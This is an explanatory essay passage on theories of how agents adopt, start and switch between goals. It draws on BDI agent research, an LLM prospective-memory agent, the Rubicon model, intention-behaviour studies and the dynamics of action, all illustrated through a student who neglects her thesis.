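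The unwritten paper needs a different explanation, because the student approves of writing it and it conflicts with nothing she likes better. If she has also settled on writing it up from her notes, she has a future-directed intention, and a belief at the checking stage may be keeping her from acting on it. She may think that she can't start until a journal announces its special issue, or that she is no good at short papers. Losing that belief should then be enough to get her writing. If she has no such belief and still doesn't write, her case is evidence against the model.

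### What the stages leave out

Paglieri and Castelfranchi list, among other open problems, whether the beliefs in their model include implicit ones, which matters for that last case. If they do, a theorist can always explain the missing paper by adding a blocking belief afterwards, which makes the explanation as circular as revealed preference. If they don't, the assumption that every goal rests on beliefs looks too strong.

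They also doubted whether the order is fixed. Planning can come before deliberation, for example when the student has to work out how she would maintain the program before she can judge how much time and effort it would take. They were also unsure whether the stages happen one after another, and hypothesized that the processes run in parallel and that the sequence is a reconstruction of their combined effect. In that case, the student might be fixing the bug while still deliberating about whether to fix it, and the model would show which beliefs matter but not when she adopted the goal.

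The last concession is that emotion might activate a goal without any belief. Castelfranchi went further in the slides for a 2011 lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, where he holds that bodily needs and emotions can change how much a goal weighs in a decision, and so change the decision, without changing what the agent believes. By 2022 he accepted that impulses, habits and reactive rules can bypass deliberation. If the stranger's distress is what moves the student at ten at night, it is a mistake to look for a belief that changed.

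An intention needn't start from a desire, either. Castelfranchi (2014) argues in *Intentions in the Light of Goals* that desires are just one kind of goal that can lead to intentions. Others come from duties and from other people's requests, such as a bug report. According to the 2011 slides, an agent that takes over another's goal has that goal because it believes the other agent has it, and for as long as the other agent does. This describes the student's first favour well, but not the maintenance, which continues after any particular stranger stops needing it.

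The definitions also have trouble explaining why agents persist with a goal. By the eighth month, the student can see that her thesis is late. If she now believes that the program takes too much time, the definitions imply that it should stop being a chosen goal, yet she keeps working on it. Castelfranchi's 2022 account adds that choosing a goal creates a commitment, "a mortgage on our future decisions", which gives that goal priority over new competing goals. This describes her behavior reasonably well, but nothing in the earlier definitions would produce such a commitment, and the 2006 slides list commitment as a topic for future work.

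### How existing plans screen new options

A better-developed account of persistence starts from the fact that thinking takes time. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) outlined an agent whose existing plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do. As Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the agent checks each new option against its current intentions and deliberates about the compatible ones. A filter discards incompatible options by default, but a *filter override* can send one on to deliberation if it looks important enough.

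In Cariani's example, a person has bought train tickets to see a Broadway musical and no longer considers other ways to spend the weekend. Then one of her favourite artists announces a concert near Washington. The override only puts the concert back among her options. She still has to deliberate between the concert and the musical, and she may well go to New York as planned.

The override has to take less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. It therefore has to be fallible, because an override that let through exactly the options deliberation would select would make deliberation unnecessary. Bratman and his colleagues did not specify what criteria the override should use.

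Maintenance can pass such a filter without an override, because plans are partial and often leave open when things will happen. If the student intends to finish the thesis by next summer, spending an hour on a bug report at four o'clock on Tuesday is compatible with that intention. It would have been ruled out if the student had intended to write from two until six every Tuesday. If people filter their options in anything like this way, a vaguely planned main goal does little to exclude side goals that come up as small tasks.

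The filter can also protect the side goal. Once the student has planned to release a new version on Friday, spending Friday on chapter three conflicts with that plan, so she will consider it only if an override lets it through. The filter compares new options with the agent's existing commitments, even if the agent never judged those commitments to be worthwhile.

### When does it pay to stay committed?

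In the experiments Cariani reviews, researchers varied how readily an agent reconsiders. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette tested their agent in Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles, movable tiles and holes. The agent earns points by pushing tiles into a hole until it is full, while new holes keep appearing elsewhere. They meant this task as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office.

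Their override used a single threshold, *v*. The agent reconsidered its current hole only if

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > *v*

A high *v* produces an agent that is hard to distract. If *v* is minus infinity, every option goes to deliberation. In the more sophisticated of their two methods of deliberation, the agent then compared holes by a "likely value", which divides a hole's score by the work of filling it:

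likely value = score ÷ (distance to the hole + twice the sum of the distances from the hole to the tiles it needs)

The override saves effort by comparing only points, so it can miss an opportunity that depends on distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is heading for a 12-point hole four steps away, which needs two tiles, one and three steps from the hole. The hole's likely value is 12 ÷ (4 + 2 + 6), or 1. An 8-point hole then appears two steps away and needs one tile, one step from the hole. Its likely value is 8 ÷ (2 + 2), or 2. Deliberation would favour the new hole, but the difference in points is −4, so an agent with *v* set at 0 never considers it.

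David Kinny and Michael Georgeff (1991) varied commitment more simply, by changing how often agents in a version of Tileworld reconsidered their intentions. Their *cautious* agent deliberated afresh at every clock tick, their *bold* agent reconsidered only after completing its current intention, and others reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed very fast.

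The first result follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a move takes one unit of time, a round of deliberation takes two, and the hole is ten moves away. A bold agent, which deliberates only once, arrives after 12 units, while an agent that deliberates before every move arrives after 30. If nothing relevant changes on the way, the extra 18 units are wasted. In a fast-changing world, however, the bold agent spends its moves walking away from better holes.

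Neither policy responds to what has changed, which is Cariani's main complaint. A later approach, by Schut and colleagues, divides the average distance to any location on the grid by the number of new holes, then compares the result with the number of steps to the intended hole. If the intended hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 12, one new hole gives 12, which is more than 6, so the agent keeps going. Three new holes give 4, which is less than 6, so it stops to think. Cariani objects that this rule leaves out how much the new holes are worth, and that calling it reasoning about reasoning adds little, because the agent is only running a simple test on its surroundings.

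These experiments measure which policy earns the most points, not which policy people follow. They also contain no side goals in the strict sense, since every hole is a means to the same score. But they do show that ignoring new options can be sensible. The student may struggle because her inbox changes quickly and her thesis slowly, so a habit of reconsidering that suits her inbox wastes time when she works on her thesis.

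### How a dormant goal gets attention

Cariani himself proposes that an agent should reconsider when some incompatible option is valuable enough along a dimension it can assess with almost no effort. He rejects comparing the overall desirability of the options, because that takes nearly as much effort as deliberating. This is a recommendation for designers, but if human attention works in a similar way, a bug report is more likely than the short paper to make the student reconsider, because the student can take in the stranger's name and the description of the damage at a glance, and nothing about the paper can be taken in that quickly.

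Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on the design of minds, and his student Luc Beaudoin proposed that processes outside attention keep producing new motives, and that a filter stops most of them from interrupting whatever the agent is thinking about. They called a motive's power to get through the filter its *insistence*, as distinct from its *importance*, which is how much it would matter to satisfy it. The agent has to assign insistence by quick, rough methods, because carefully assessing importance would use up the attention that the filter protects. A motive's insistence therefore may not match its importance, so a trivial motive can interrupt the agent while the filter holds back a vital one.

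Insistence helps explain both of the student's puzzling goals. The paper may be important to her but not insistent, so it rarely comes to mind when she could act on it. Bug reports may be insistent even though they matter less to her. But when a motive gets through the filter, the agent only considers it and can still reject it. High insistence would therefore explain why the student keeps thinking about bug reports, but not why she answers them. The theory also needs a way to measure insistence other than observing what interrupts her.

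The computer scientists Shakil Khan and Yves Lespérance explain dormant goals without referring to attention. In *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (2010), they rank all of an agent's goals by priority. The agent starts with every future it considers possible and works down the list, checking whether any remaining future would achieve each goal. If so, the goal becomes active and the agent discards the futures that wouldn't achieve it. If not, the goal stays on the list but is inactive.

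Their example is an agent that wants, in this order, to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy. It knows that a PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy. Being rich comes first, so that goal is active. The agent doesn't get a PhD in any future where it is rich, so the PhD is inactive. It is happy in some of those futures, so being happy is active too. Then the agent goes bankrupt and can no longer be rich. When it works down the list again, the PhD becomes active, and being happy becomes inactive because it conflicts with the PhD.

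The agent needed no new desire or change of priorities to start pursuing its PhD. The same event made another goal inactive, although the agent had neither achieved nor abandoned that goal and it was still possible. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that active goals persist less than Bratman's intentions do, because the agent recalculates the best set of goals at every step. They call this an idealized form of rationality and note that it could waste the agent's resources.

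Some side goals probably do begin this way, when a main goal fails and a waiting goal takes its place. The student's side goal did not, because her thesis was still possible throughout. The logic allows for her case only because getting a PhD *eventually* is consistent with maintaining a program now, so both goals are active together. The word "eventually" also allows the short paper to stall, because no axiom requires her to start on a particular day.

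### Adopting a goal by instruction

In Khan and Lespérance's logic, an agent adds goals to its list through an action called *adopt* and removes them through one called *drop*. It can adopt any goal it doesn't already have. An earlier version, *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, places each newly adopted goal at the bottom of the list. It also records a subgoal together with its parent, as "work hard and be rich" rather than "work hard", so that when the agent drops the parent it automatically drops the subgoal. Such an agent would keep working hard after giving up on being rich only if it had adopted hard work as a separate goal.

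Programming languages for agents contain the same operations. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, introduced a language called GOAL because earlier languages represented goals as plans of action and couldn't represent the state of affairs the agent was trying to bring about. A GOAL agent has one database of beliefs and another of goals. It can't have a goal that it believes it has already achieved, so updating its beliefs can remove a goal. Otherwise, its goals change only when it executes *adopt* or *drop*. It can have conflicting goals, such as being at home and being at the movies.

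The agent executes *adopt* because of a rule that the programmer wrote. *GOAL-DTU* (2020) describes a team of agents written in this language for a programming contest. In each cycle, an agent processes its percepts and messages, then goes through its list of rules and takes the first valid action. When several actions are valid, the order of the rules therefore determines which one it takes. If somebody programmed the student this way, with "if a bug report arrives, adopt the goal of fixing it" one line above "if the morning is free, adopt the goal of writing", she would maintain the program whenever there were reports. The rules and their order would fully explain her behaviour, without reference to how much she valued either activity.

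Recent agents based on language models replace some of these rules with the model's own judgement. In the system described in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, an intention is *pending* if the agent has stored it and nothing has yet resolved it, *ready* if the agent judges that the present situation calls for action, and *issued* once the agent has acted. A pending intention may never become ready, and a ready one may never be issued. Suppose a user asks the agent to share some slides after they have been approved. If the same slides come up later in a discussion of revisions, the intention should stay pending. It becomes ready only when the agent receives notice of approval.

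The researchers tested this on a benchmark of delayed tasks covering seven simulated days and 80 decisions. Without a memory system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 43% of its scheduled intentions on time. With the new system it carried out 70% and gave fewer false alarms. In one case the agent had to telephone an insurance desk at a set time. Two older memory systems retrieved the right intention whenever something related came up, and proposed calling too early. One of them proposed the call again after the user had cancelled it. On a second benchmark, several ordinary memory systems made a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, perform worse than it did without one. Evidently, remembering an intention does not always help an agent judge when to act on it.

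Keeping intentions from one event to the next contributed less to the result than one might expect from the system's design. When the researchers made the system discard its pending intentions at each new event, the main score fell by only about two points out of a hundred. Removing the links between each intention and the evidence for it lowered Haiku's score by more than eight points and more than doubled its false alarms. The system leaves little room for side goals because it forms an intention only if it can cite an instruction or a well-supported need of the user. The researchers specify that being able to do something is not evidence that the user wants it done.

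### Explanation or stipulation?

In a program, the programmer only has to stipulate the step. The GOAL agent adopts a goal because it is following a rule, and anyone can confirm this by reading or changing the rule. The language-model agent is less transparent because a trained model decides when an intention is ready, and the framework records the decision but not how the model reached it. The logic of prioritized goals determines which goals are active but includes nothing that triggers *adopt*.

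When applied to people, these theories are hypotheses, and parts of them are hard to test. Paglieri and Castelfranchi define an intention as a certain combination of goals and beliefs, so no experiment could show that an agent has the combination but lacks the intention. Their claim that particular beliefs block particular goals is easier to test. If some maintainers of free software learned that a competent volunteer had taken over, they would believe that their goal would be achieved without them and, according to the theory, should stop pursuing it. Any who kept competing with the volunteer would either want something other than a working program or be pursuing a goal in a way that the theory rules out.

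The theories are weakest on the last step, from an executive goal to a movement of the hands. The tortoise could have an executive goal, with no belief blocking it, and still not move. Paglieri and Castelfranchi suggest that an intention prepares the conditions for a simpler mechanism, an *anticipatory classifier*, which links a condition to an action and an expected result and fires when the condition holds. Castelfranchi points out that someone who intends to open a door doesn't separately intend to bend each finger. Deliberate actions would then ultimately depend on the same kind of mechanism as automatic ones, and whether an agent starts on a goal could depend on whether its surroundings ever supply the condition. Each new bug report supplies such a condition, while nothing on the student's desk does so for the paper.

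## How often do people act on what they want or intend?

Psychologists have to study people to find out when they take up a goal, whereas the designer of an artificial agent can stipulate it. One influential theory holds that the crucial event is a decision. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer (1987), in *Thought Contents and Cognitive Functioning in Motivational versus Volitional States of Mind*, compared this decision to Julius Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, which committed him to civil war. They held that once people have decided on a goal, they stop asking whether it is worth pursuing and start working out how to achieve it.

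### The Rubicon model

The model divides a course of action into four phases, which Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Steller (1990), in *Deliberative and Implemental Mind-Sets*, describe as follows:

1. In the *predecisional* phase, a person has more wishes than they can fulfil and considers which to pursue. The phase ends when they decide on one.
2. In the *preactional* phase, they plan when, where and how to pursue it.
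3. The *actional* phase starts with the first action towards the goal.
4. In the *postactional* phase, they evaluate the outcome.

Adoption therefore comes between the first and second phases, and initiation between the second and third. *Motivation and volition in the course of action* (Achtziger and Gollwitzer, 2018) describes these clear boundaries as the model's main innovation.

Heckhausen and Gollwitzer expected thinking to change at the first boundary, when people choose a goal, because the task changes. To choose well, people need an accurate view of what each goal offers and how likely they are to achieve it. After they choose, further doubts get in the way, so they become "narrow-minded partisans of their plans of action".

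How to help the student write her paper depends on whether she has already decided to write it. Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2020) argue in *Changing behavior using the model of action phases* that people who haven't yet decided on a goal need reasons to pursue it, while people who have decided need strategies for carrying it out.

### Does a decision end the weighing?

Heckhausen and Gollwitzer told 82 female university students that they would take a creativity test by making up a story from a set of pictures. Half of the women could choose between black-and-white and colour pictures. The experimenters interrupted some of these women shortly before they chose and others 90 seconds afterwards, and asked what they had been thinking about. Two raters counted the thoughts about which set to choose. Women interrupted before choosing averaged 3.34 such thoughts, compared with 0.79 for those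 interrupted afterwards.

This fits the model, but it doesn't show that commitment prevents further weighing. The women had already registered their choice by pressing a button, and nobody had given them new information about the pictures, so they had little reason to keep comparing them. A stronger test would be to give people a good reason to reconsider and see whether they ignored it. The women didn't fill the time with planning either. Thoughts about how to write the story rose only from 0.05 to 0.30, while thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 1.30 to 2.57. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer suggested that the task needed little advance planning.

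The experimenters assigned the other half of the women one of the two sets. These women did little weighing, averaging 1.11 such thoughts before they learned which set they would get and 0.84 afterwards. Yet once they knew, they thought about how to write the story roughly as often as the women who had chosen. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer concluded that people start thinking about how to carry out a goal when they feel called upon to do so, whether or not they chose it.

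This may be the study's most useful result for explaining side goals. A stranger's bug report could lead the student to plan a repair even though she never decided to maintain the program. But the women had agreed to take part in an experiment, and people may respond differently to a stranger's email than to an experimenter's instructions.

In a second experiment, with 64 women, Heckhausen and Gollwitzer tested whether undecided people take in more information. Among women who were about to choose between the picture sets, the longest list of words they could remember rose from an average of 5.13 words at the start of the session to 5.63. Among women who had just chosen, it stayed at about 5.2. Being undecided did not improve arithmetic in a further study, so the researchers doubted that it simply makes people more alert.

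### Mindsets that carry over to other tasks

Gollwitzer and colleagues called these two ways of thinking the *deliberative* mindset, which suits choosing a goal, and the *implemental* mindset, which suits carrying one out. They predicted that each mindset would persist for a while after a person turned to something unrelated.

Ninety-seven male students took part in what they were told were two separate studies. In the first, one group listed the pros and cons of resolving a personal problem, such as whether to move out of their parents' home. A second group planned when, where and how to carry out a project they had already decided on, and a control group looked at nature photographs. In the second study, all of them continued three fairy tales. In one, a king has to go to war and knows nobody he can trust to look after his daughter.

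| Average number of episodes in which the characters… | After weighing a problem | Control | After planning a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliberate about what to do | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| plan or carry out a chosen course | 5.81 | 6.94 | 7.85 |

In another experiment, Gollwitzer and colleagues showed 69 men the thoughts of people facing personal decisions, such as an elderly woman wondering whether to invite her grandchildren for the summer. Some of the thoughts were about whether to act and others were about how. Men who were still choosing materials for a creativity test remembered, on average, 7.29 thoughts about whether to act and 4.88 about how. Men who had already chosen remembered 6.11 and 8.17. The groups differed mostly in how many thoughts about how to act they remembered, and their recall of the other thoughts did not differ significantly.

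Later experiments have given mixed results. In *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction*, 151 participants predicted how long they would take to complete personal goals, and those in an implemental mindset gave shorter estimates. A second study, with 78 participants, only partly replicated this. Ludwig and Sommer (2024), in *Mindsets and politically motivated reasoning about fake news*, induced the mindsets online and analysed data from 497 people. They expected the implemental mindset to make people more likely to believe headlines that favoured their own political side. Their checks indicated that the induction had worked, but neither mindset changed the bias. The experiment applied the theory to a new area rather than repeating the original experiments, so it mainly counts against the idea that a decision makes people partisan about everything.

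The experiments with fairy tales and slides show that people who are planning think differently from people who are still choosing. Neither experiment measured whether the men went on to pursue their goals, so we can't tell from them whether the change in thinking gets anyone to act.

### Intentions that people don't act on

Researchers have compared people's intentions with their behaviour, mostly for health behaviours such as exercise. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between what people intend and what they later do, across 465 studies. The correlation drops to 0.22 in studies that control for past behaviour. Someone who already runs every morning will probably say that she intends to run tomorrow, but she might run from habit even without intending to.

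To find out whether intentions *cause* behaviour, researchers have to change people's intentions and see whether their behaviour changes too. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which an intervention had significantly strengthened people's intentions relative to a comparison group. On average, the interventions strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received an intervention had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64%.

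Some of the change in behaviour may not have come from the change in intentions. Conner and Norman report that Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments in which intentions changed by only 0.07 standard deviations but behaviour changed by 0.20. The interventions may also have had other effects, such as making people more confident that they could succeed. Later reviews also found that behaviour changes less than intentions do, but the size of the difference varied. In 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions changed by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15. In 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating, intentions changed by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41.

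People sometimes change their minds before the time comes to act, but this probably explains only some of the gap between intention and behaviour. Conner and Norman cite a study in which the correlation between the two was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 among people whose intentions were less stable. Even 0.60 is well short of a perfect match. Conner and Norman also report that people are more likely to act on an intention when they give it priority over other goals. The student could keep intending to write her paper and still work on her thesis every week instead, because she gives the thesis priority.

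A correlation also doesn't show whether people failed to act on an intention or acted without one. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich et al., 2015) describes Orbell and Sheeran's method of sorting people by whether they intended to act and whether they did. One mismatched group intended to act but didn't, as may be true of the student and her paper. The other group acted without intending to, which is closer to how she came to maintain the program. Most of this research is meant to help the first group, because researchers usually study behaviour they want people to take up.

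### Deciding in advance when to start

Gollwitzer proposed that people can get themselves to act by making a more specific kind of plan, which he called an *implementation intention*. A *goal intention* has the form "I want to achieve X", while an implementation intention has the form "If situation Y arises, I will do Z", where Z is a step towards X. For example, the student could plan that if she gets a seat on Monday's train, she will open the file and write the first paragraph of her paper.

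Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that such a plan creates a strong mental link between a situation and a response, so that the situation triggers the response. With only a goal intention, the student has to notice that a free half hour would be a good time to write, choose writing over her other tasks, and decide what to do first. With the plan, she has already made those decisions and only has to recognise the situation. This resembles the anticipatory classifier that Paglieri and Castelfranchi placed at the end of their stages, except that here the person sets up the link deliberately.

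*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found that implementation intentions improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations and helped people get started. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The effects were larger when people used the if-then format, rehearsed the plan and were highly motivated.

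Publication bias could make these averages too high, because researchers may be more likely to publish experiments in which planning helped. Combining 642 tests instead of 94 makes the average more precise but doesn't correct this bias. The finding that the plan's format matters is less affected, as long as researchers were about equally likely to publish failures for both kinds of plan.

Because if-then plans work best for people who are already highly motivated, they seem to help people carry out existing goals more than acquire new ones. But a situation can prompt an action without such a plan, as each bug report does for the student. She could use an if-then plan to protect her thesis, such as "if a report arrives before Friday, I will file it unread."

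### Desires that people act on anyway

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) studied the opposite failure, in which people do something that conflicts with their goals. For a week, 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, most of them students, carried handheld devices that signalled them at seven unpredictable moments a day. Each time, they reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, how strong it was, how much it conflicted with their personal goals, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they had acted on it.

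The participants reported 7,827 desires, most often to eat, sleep or drink. About 47% of the desires conflicted at least mildly with another goal, and participants tried to resist 42% of all desires. They acted on 69.6% of the desires they didn't resist and 17.4% of those they did. This suggests that people tried to resist but gave in about 7% of the time (17.4% of 42%), or just under three times per person among the moments sampled that week.

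The more a desire conflicted with other goals, the less likely people were to act on it. But once Hofmann and colleagues accounted for people's attempts to resist, conflict made almost no further difference. If this reflects cause and effect, noticing that a desire threatens a goal protects the goal only by leading the person to resist. At ten at night, the student may know that she should be finishing her chapter but answer the bug report anyway, because she doesn't try to stop herself. However, participants reported conflict, resistance and behaviour at the same time, so some who had given in may have decided afterwards that they hadn't really tried to resist.

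People gave in to about 11% of the weakest desires they resisted and 26% of the strongest, but when they didn't resist, stronger desires were no more likely to lead to action than weaker ones. This is not obviously what we would expect if the strongest desire always won. When people wanted to do something that others around them were already doing, they resisted less and were more likely to join in.

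People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported weaker desires and less conflict, and they tried to resist less often. When they did resist, they succeeded no more often than other people. *Beyond resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) also describes people with high self-control as having fewer conflicts between desires and goals, not necessarily as better at resisting in the moment. They may arrange their lives so that temptations rarely arise. For the student, turning off email notifications might work better than struggling with each message.

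### Readiness without a decision

On the Rubicon model, a person acquires a goal by deciding on it. Kruglanski, Chernikova and Schori-Eyal (2014), in *From Readiness to Action*, offer a competing account in which a desire turns into a goal when two quantities become large enough. One is the person's expectancy (*E*), the probability they give to satisfying the desire. The other is their *motivational readiness* (MR), an inclination to act on the desire whether or not they ever do. It depends on expectancy and on how much they want the outcome (*W*):

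MR = W^(E + 1), where E lies between 0 and 1

If somebody doesn't want something, their readiness is zero however easily they could get it. If they want it but see no chance of getting it, their readiness equals *W*. Older theories multiplied desire by the perceived chance of success, so a person with no hope had no motivation. Kruglanski and colleagues give the counterexample of a castaway who screams at a passing plane although he is sure nobody on board can hear him.

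The formula only works if any want above zero counts as at least 1. If *W* is 4, raising *E* from 0 to 1 increases readiness from 4 to 16. But if *W* is 0.5, the same rise reduces readiness from 0.5 to 0.25, which contradicts the theory's claim that expectancy strengthens a want.

Readiness becomes a goal only if readiness and expectancy each reach a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thresholds are 6 for readiness and 0.3 for expectancy. The student wants the paper at strength 5 but gives herself only a 0.2 chance of finishing it. Her readiness is 5^1.2, or about 6.9, which is high enough, but her expectancy is too low, so the paper does not become a goal. She wants to fix strangers' bugs only at strength 3 but is 0.9 sure that she can. Her readiness is 3^1.9, or about 8.1, so both readiness and expectancy reach their thresholds. She therefore adopts the goal she wants less,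 without ever deciding between the two.

A person acts on a goal only if the driving force is at least as large as the restraining force. The driving force depends on how important the goal is and how much mental energy the person has. The restraining force depends on how demanding the task is, how much the person wants to save energy, and which other goals compete for that energy. The everyday-temptations data are consistent with this. Without resistance, even a weak desire may be strong enough to produce action, so a stronger one would be no more likely to do so. Resistance would raise the force needed, so stronger desires would lead to action more often than weaker ones. But Hofmann and colleagues did not set out to test this theory, and other theories could explain the same pattern.

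According to the theory, people may also look for a better situation when their surroundings offer no way to satisfy a want. For example, someone who finds her refrigerator empty may go to a shop. The student's willingness to move her program to another site fits this description.

The two theories disagree about what happens when a goal becomes less attractive. In Kruglanski and colleagues' equations, a goal disappears once readiness or expectancy falls below the level needed to form it. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer claimed that people stop weighing a goal once they have decided on it. If so, the goal should survive a drop that would have kept them from choosing it. An experimenter could test for this difference by lowering people's expectations by the same amount before and after they commit.

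Kruglanski and colleagues say that researchers have tested only parts of their model, and they do not specify how high the thresholds are. But they suggest ways to measure readiness without waiting for the action it is supposed to explain. For example, one researcher held rats back in a harness on the way to food and measured how hard they pulled.

### How much of this applies to side goals?

Most of these studies start with a goal that people already endorse or that an experimenter has given them. A study of whether people carry out a plan to exercise would record whether someone went running, but not that she had begun organising races for her running club and was neglecting her job. The effect sizes for intentions and if-then plans are therefore more useful for explaining why the student hasn't written her paper than why she maintains her program.

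The everyday-temptations study comes closer, because it recorded unplanned actions and counted partial ones, such as eating some of a chocolate bar. But the typical desire had lasted less than half an hour when people reported it, and only 3% of desires were for work. The researchers also did not follow any desire over weeks to see whether it became a lasting pursuit.

If she never decided to maintain the program, the Rubicon model implies that she can still weigh it impartially. If her supervisor asked her to list its benefits and drawbacks, even in the eighth month, she should assess it about as openly as a goal she hadn't taken up. If she defended it instead, she would show the partisanship that Heckhausen and Gollwitzer expected only after a decision.

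## What makes an agent switch to a side goal at one moment and not another?

Suppose the student works on her thesis all morning and opens the bug reports at noon. No new report has arrived, and she still thinks the thesis matters more, so something besides her judgement probably affected when she switched. In 1970 the psychologists John Atkinson and David Birch proposed a theory called the *dynamics of action*, in which the time of a switch depends partly on how long a person has been doing one thing and not another.

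### Tendencies that grow during other activities

Revelle (2008), in *Cues, Tendencies and Actions*, compares the theory's starting point to Newton's first law of motion. A wish persists until the person satisfies it, and it grows only if something stimulates it. Each activity has an action tendency, *T*, which the surroundings raise at a rate *F*. Doing the activity lowers the tendency again, and lowers it faster if the tendency is strong or the activity is satisfying. The letter *c* stands for how satisfying the activity is, so eating chocolate cake has a higher *c* than eating peanuts. In each unit of time:

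- a tendency that the agent is not acting on changes by F
- a tendency that the agent is acting on changes by F − cT

The agent always acts on its strongest tendency. That tendency stops changing when cT equals F, so it levels off at F/c.

Suppose the thesis has an F of 4 and a c of 0.04. While the student works on it, its tendency levels off at 4 ÷ 0.04, or 100. The program has an F of 2, and its tendency starts at 20. That tendency grows by 2 per unit of time, so it reaches 100 after 40 units and then overtakes the thesis's. The student switches to the program, although her surroundings haven't changed and she evaluates both goals as before.

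On this theory, starting one activity and persisting with another are the same problem, because an agent persists with the old activity until it starts the new one. A competing tendency can therefore determine how long an activity lasts. For example, male newts mate under water but have to surface to breathe. *A model for personality at three levels* (Revelle and Condon, 2014) cites research in which each bout of mating lasted longer when the air contained more oxygen. Presumably the extra oxygen slowed the growth of the tendency to breathe, rather than making mating more attractive.

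Revelle also assumes that success reduces a tendency and failure does not. If the student spends an evening on a bug and fails to fix it, her tendency to work on it stays high, so she should come back to it sooner than if she had succeeded. People fail more often at difficult tasks, so those tasks should leave more motivation behind.

### Why the agent would switch straight back

The original theory goes wrong just after the switch. If the program has a c of 0.01, its tendency, which is at 100 when the student starts on it, now grows at 2 − (0.01 × 100), or 1 per unit of time. The thesis tendency grows at the full rate of 4 because she is no longer working on it. One unit later the program is at 101 and the thesis is at 104, so she goes back to the thesis. Soon the program overtakes it again. She would keep alternating without settling on either, a pattern that Revelle calls "chatter".

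Atkinson and Birch dealt with this by adding delays. The first bite of a pizza doesn't immediately reduce the desire for pizza, so a new activity can run for a while before it starts to satisfy. That delay alone would not be enough with the student's numbers, because even if working on the program satisfied nothing at first, its tendency would grow at 2 and the thesis tendency at 4. There would also have to be a delay before her surroundings started rebuilding her tendency to work on the thesis.

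The equations still give a sensible long-run division of her time. If she keeps switching, the two tendencies stay roughly equal and rise together until each loses as much as it gains. This happens at a level of 300, when she spends two thirds of her time on the program. The tendency to work on the program then loses 0.01 × 300 × ⅔ = 2, and the tendency to work on the thesis loses 0.04 × 300 × ⅓ = 4, matching their gains. The program attracts her half as strongly as the thesis but gets twice as much of her time, because working on it satisfies her much less.

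### Giving actions their own inertia

Revelle's *cues-tendencies-action* model removes the chatter without the delays. Cues in the surroundings strengthen tendencies, and tendencies strengthen actions, but an action has a strength of its own that takes time to build up and die down. Actions that a person can't do together also inhibit each other. For two such actions, with the connection weights that Revelle used in one of his simulations, the equations are:

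change in tendency = cue strength − c × strength of its action

change in action = its tendency − i × its own strength − strength of the other action

Here *i* is how much an action inhibits itself, and no action's strength can fall below zero. In Revelle's simulation, one activity had a cue strength of 4 and a *c* of 0.04, and another had a cue strength of 2 and a *c* of 0.01, so the student's numbers can stay as they are.

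While she works on the thesis, the strength of that action settles at 100. The program's action can't begin until the program's tendency exceeds 100, which again takes 40 units from a start of 20. As the program's action grows, it weakens the thesis action, which then inhibits the program less, so the change speeds up. With Revelle's values for self-inhibition (0.04 for the thesis and 0.06 for the program), the thesis action falls to zero in about five units. The thesis action can't return until its tendency exceeds the strength of the program's action, which happens about 40 units after she began on the program, compared with one unit in the original theory.

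The model also explains why a weakly cued activity can be hard to stop. In Revelle's simulation, cue strength mostly determined how soon an activity started, but the activity with the lower c lasted longer once it began. Answering bug reports may be hard to stop for the same reason, if each answer leaves the student nearly as inclined to answer another.

Revelle gets this result by assuming that actions have inertia, so the model doesn't explain where the inertia comes from. The model also covers only switches between activities. A student could alternate between her thesis and her program in this way without having adopted the program as a goal.

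### Inhibition that only delays

Atkinson and Birch treated reluctance as a separate tendency *not* to do something. An inhibiting force, *I*, raises it, while the effort of resisting lowers it at a rate of *r* times its current strength. It therefore levels off at *I/r*, and unlike an action tendency, it does so whether or not the person is doing the activity. What the person does depends on the action tendency minus the reluctance.

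Suppose the student feels guilty about neglecting her thesis, which gives her a reluctance to work on the program with an I of 3 and an r of 0.05, so it levels off at 60. The program's tendency must now reach 160 to overtake the thesis at 100, which takes 70 units instead of 40. Her guilt delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because the program's tendency keeps growing while she isn't acting on it, even after the reluctance has leveled off. Revelle's own model gives the same result. He applies it to test anxiety, which should impair performance at the start of a test but not later.

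This makes the unwritten paper difficult to explain. If anything stimulates her tendency to write it, that tendency should grow until it overcomes every obstacle, yet after a year she still hasn't started. A defender can answer that the tendency grows only when something cues it, and that nothing on her desk reminds her of the paper. If so, leaving her notes beside the keyboard should eventually get her to write. If it doesn't, the defender can always say that she needs longer, unless somebody has estimated beforehand how fast the tendency grows.

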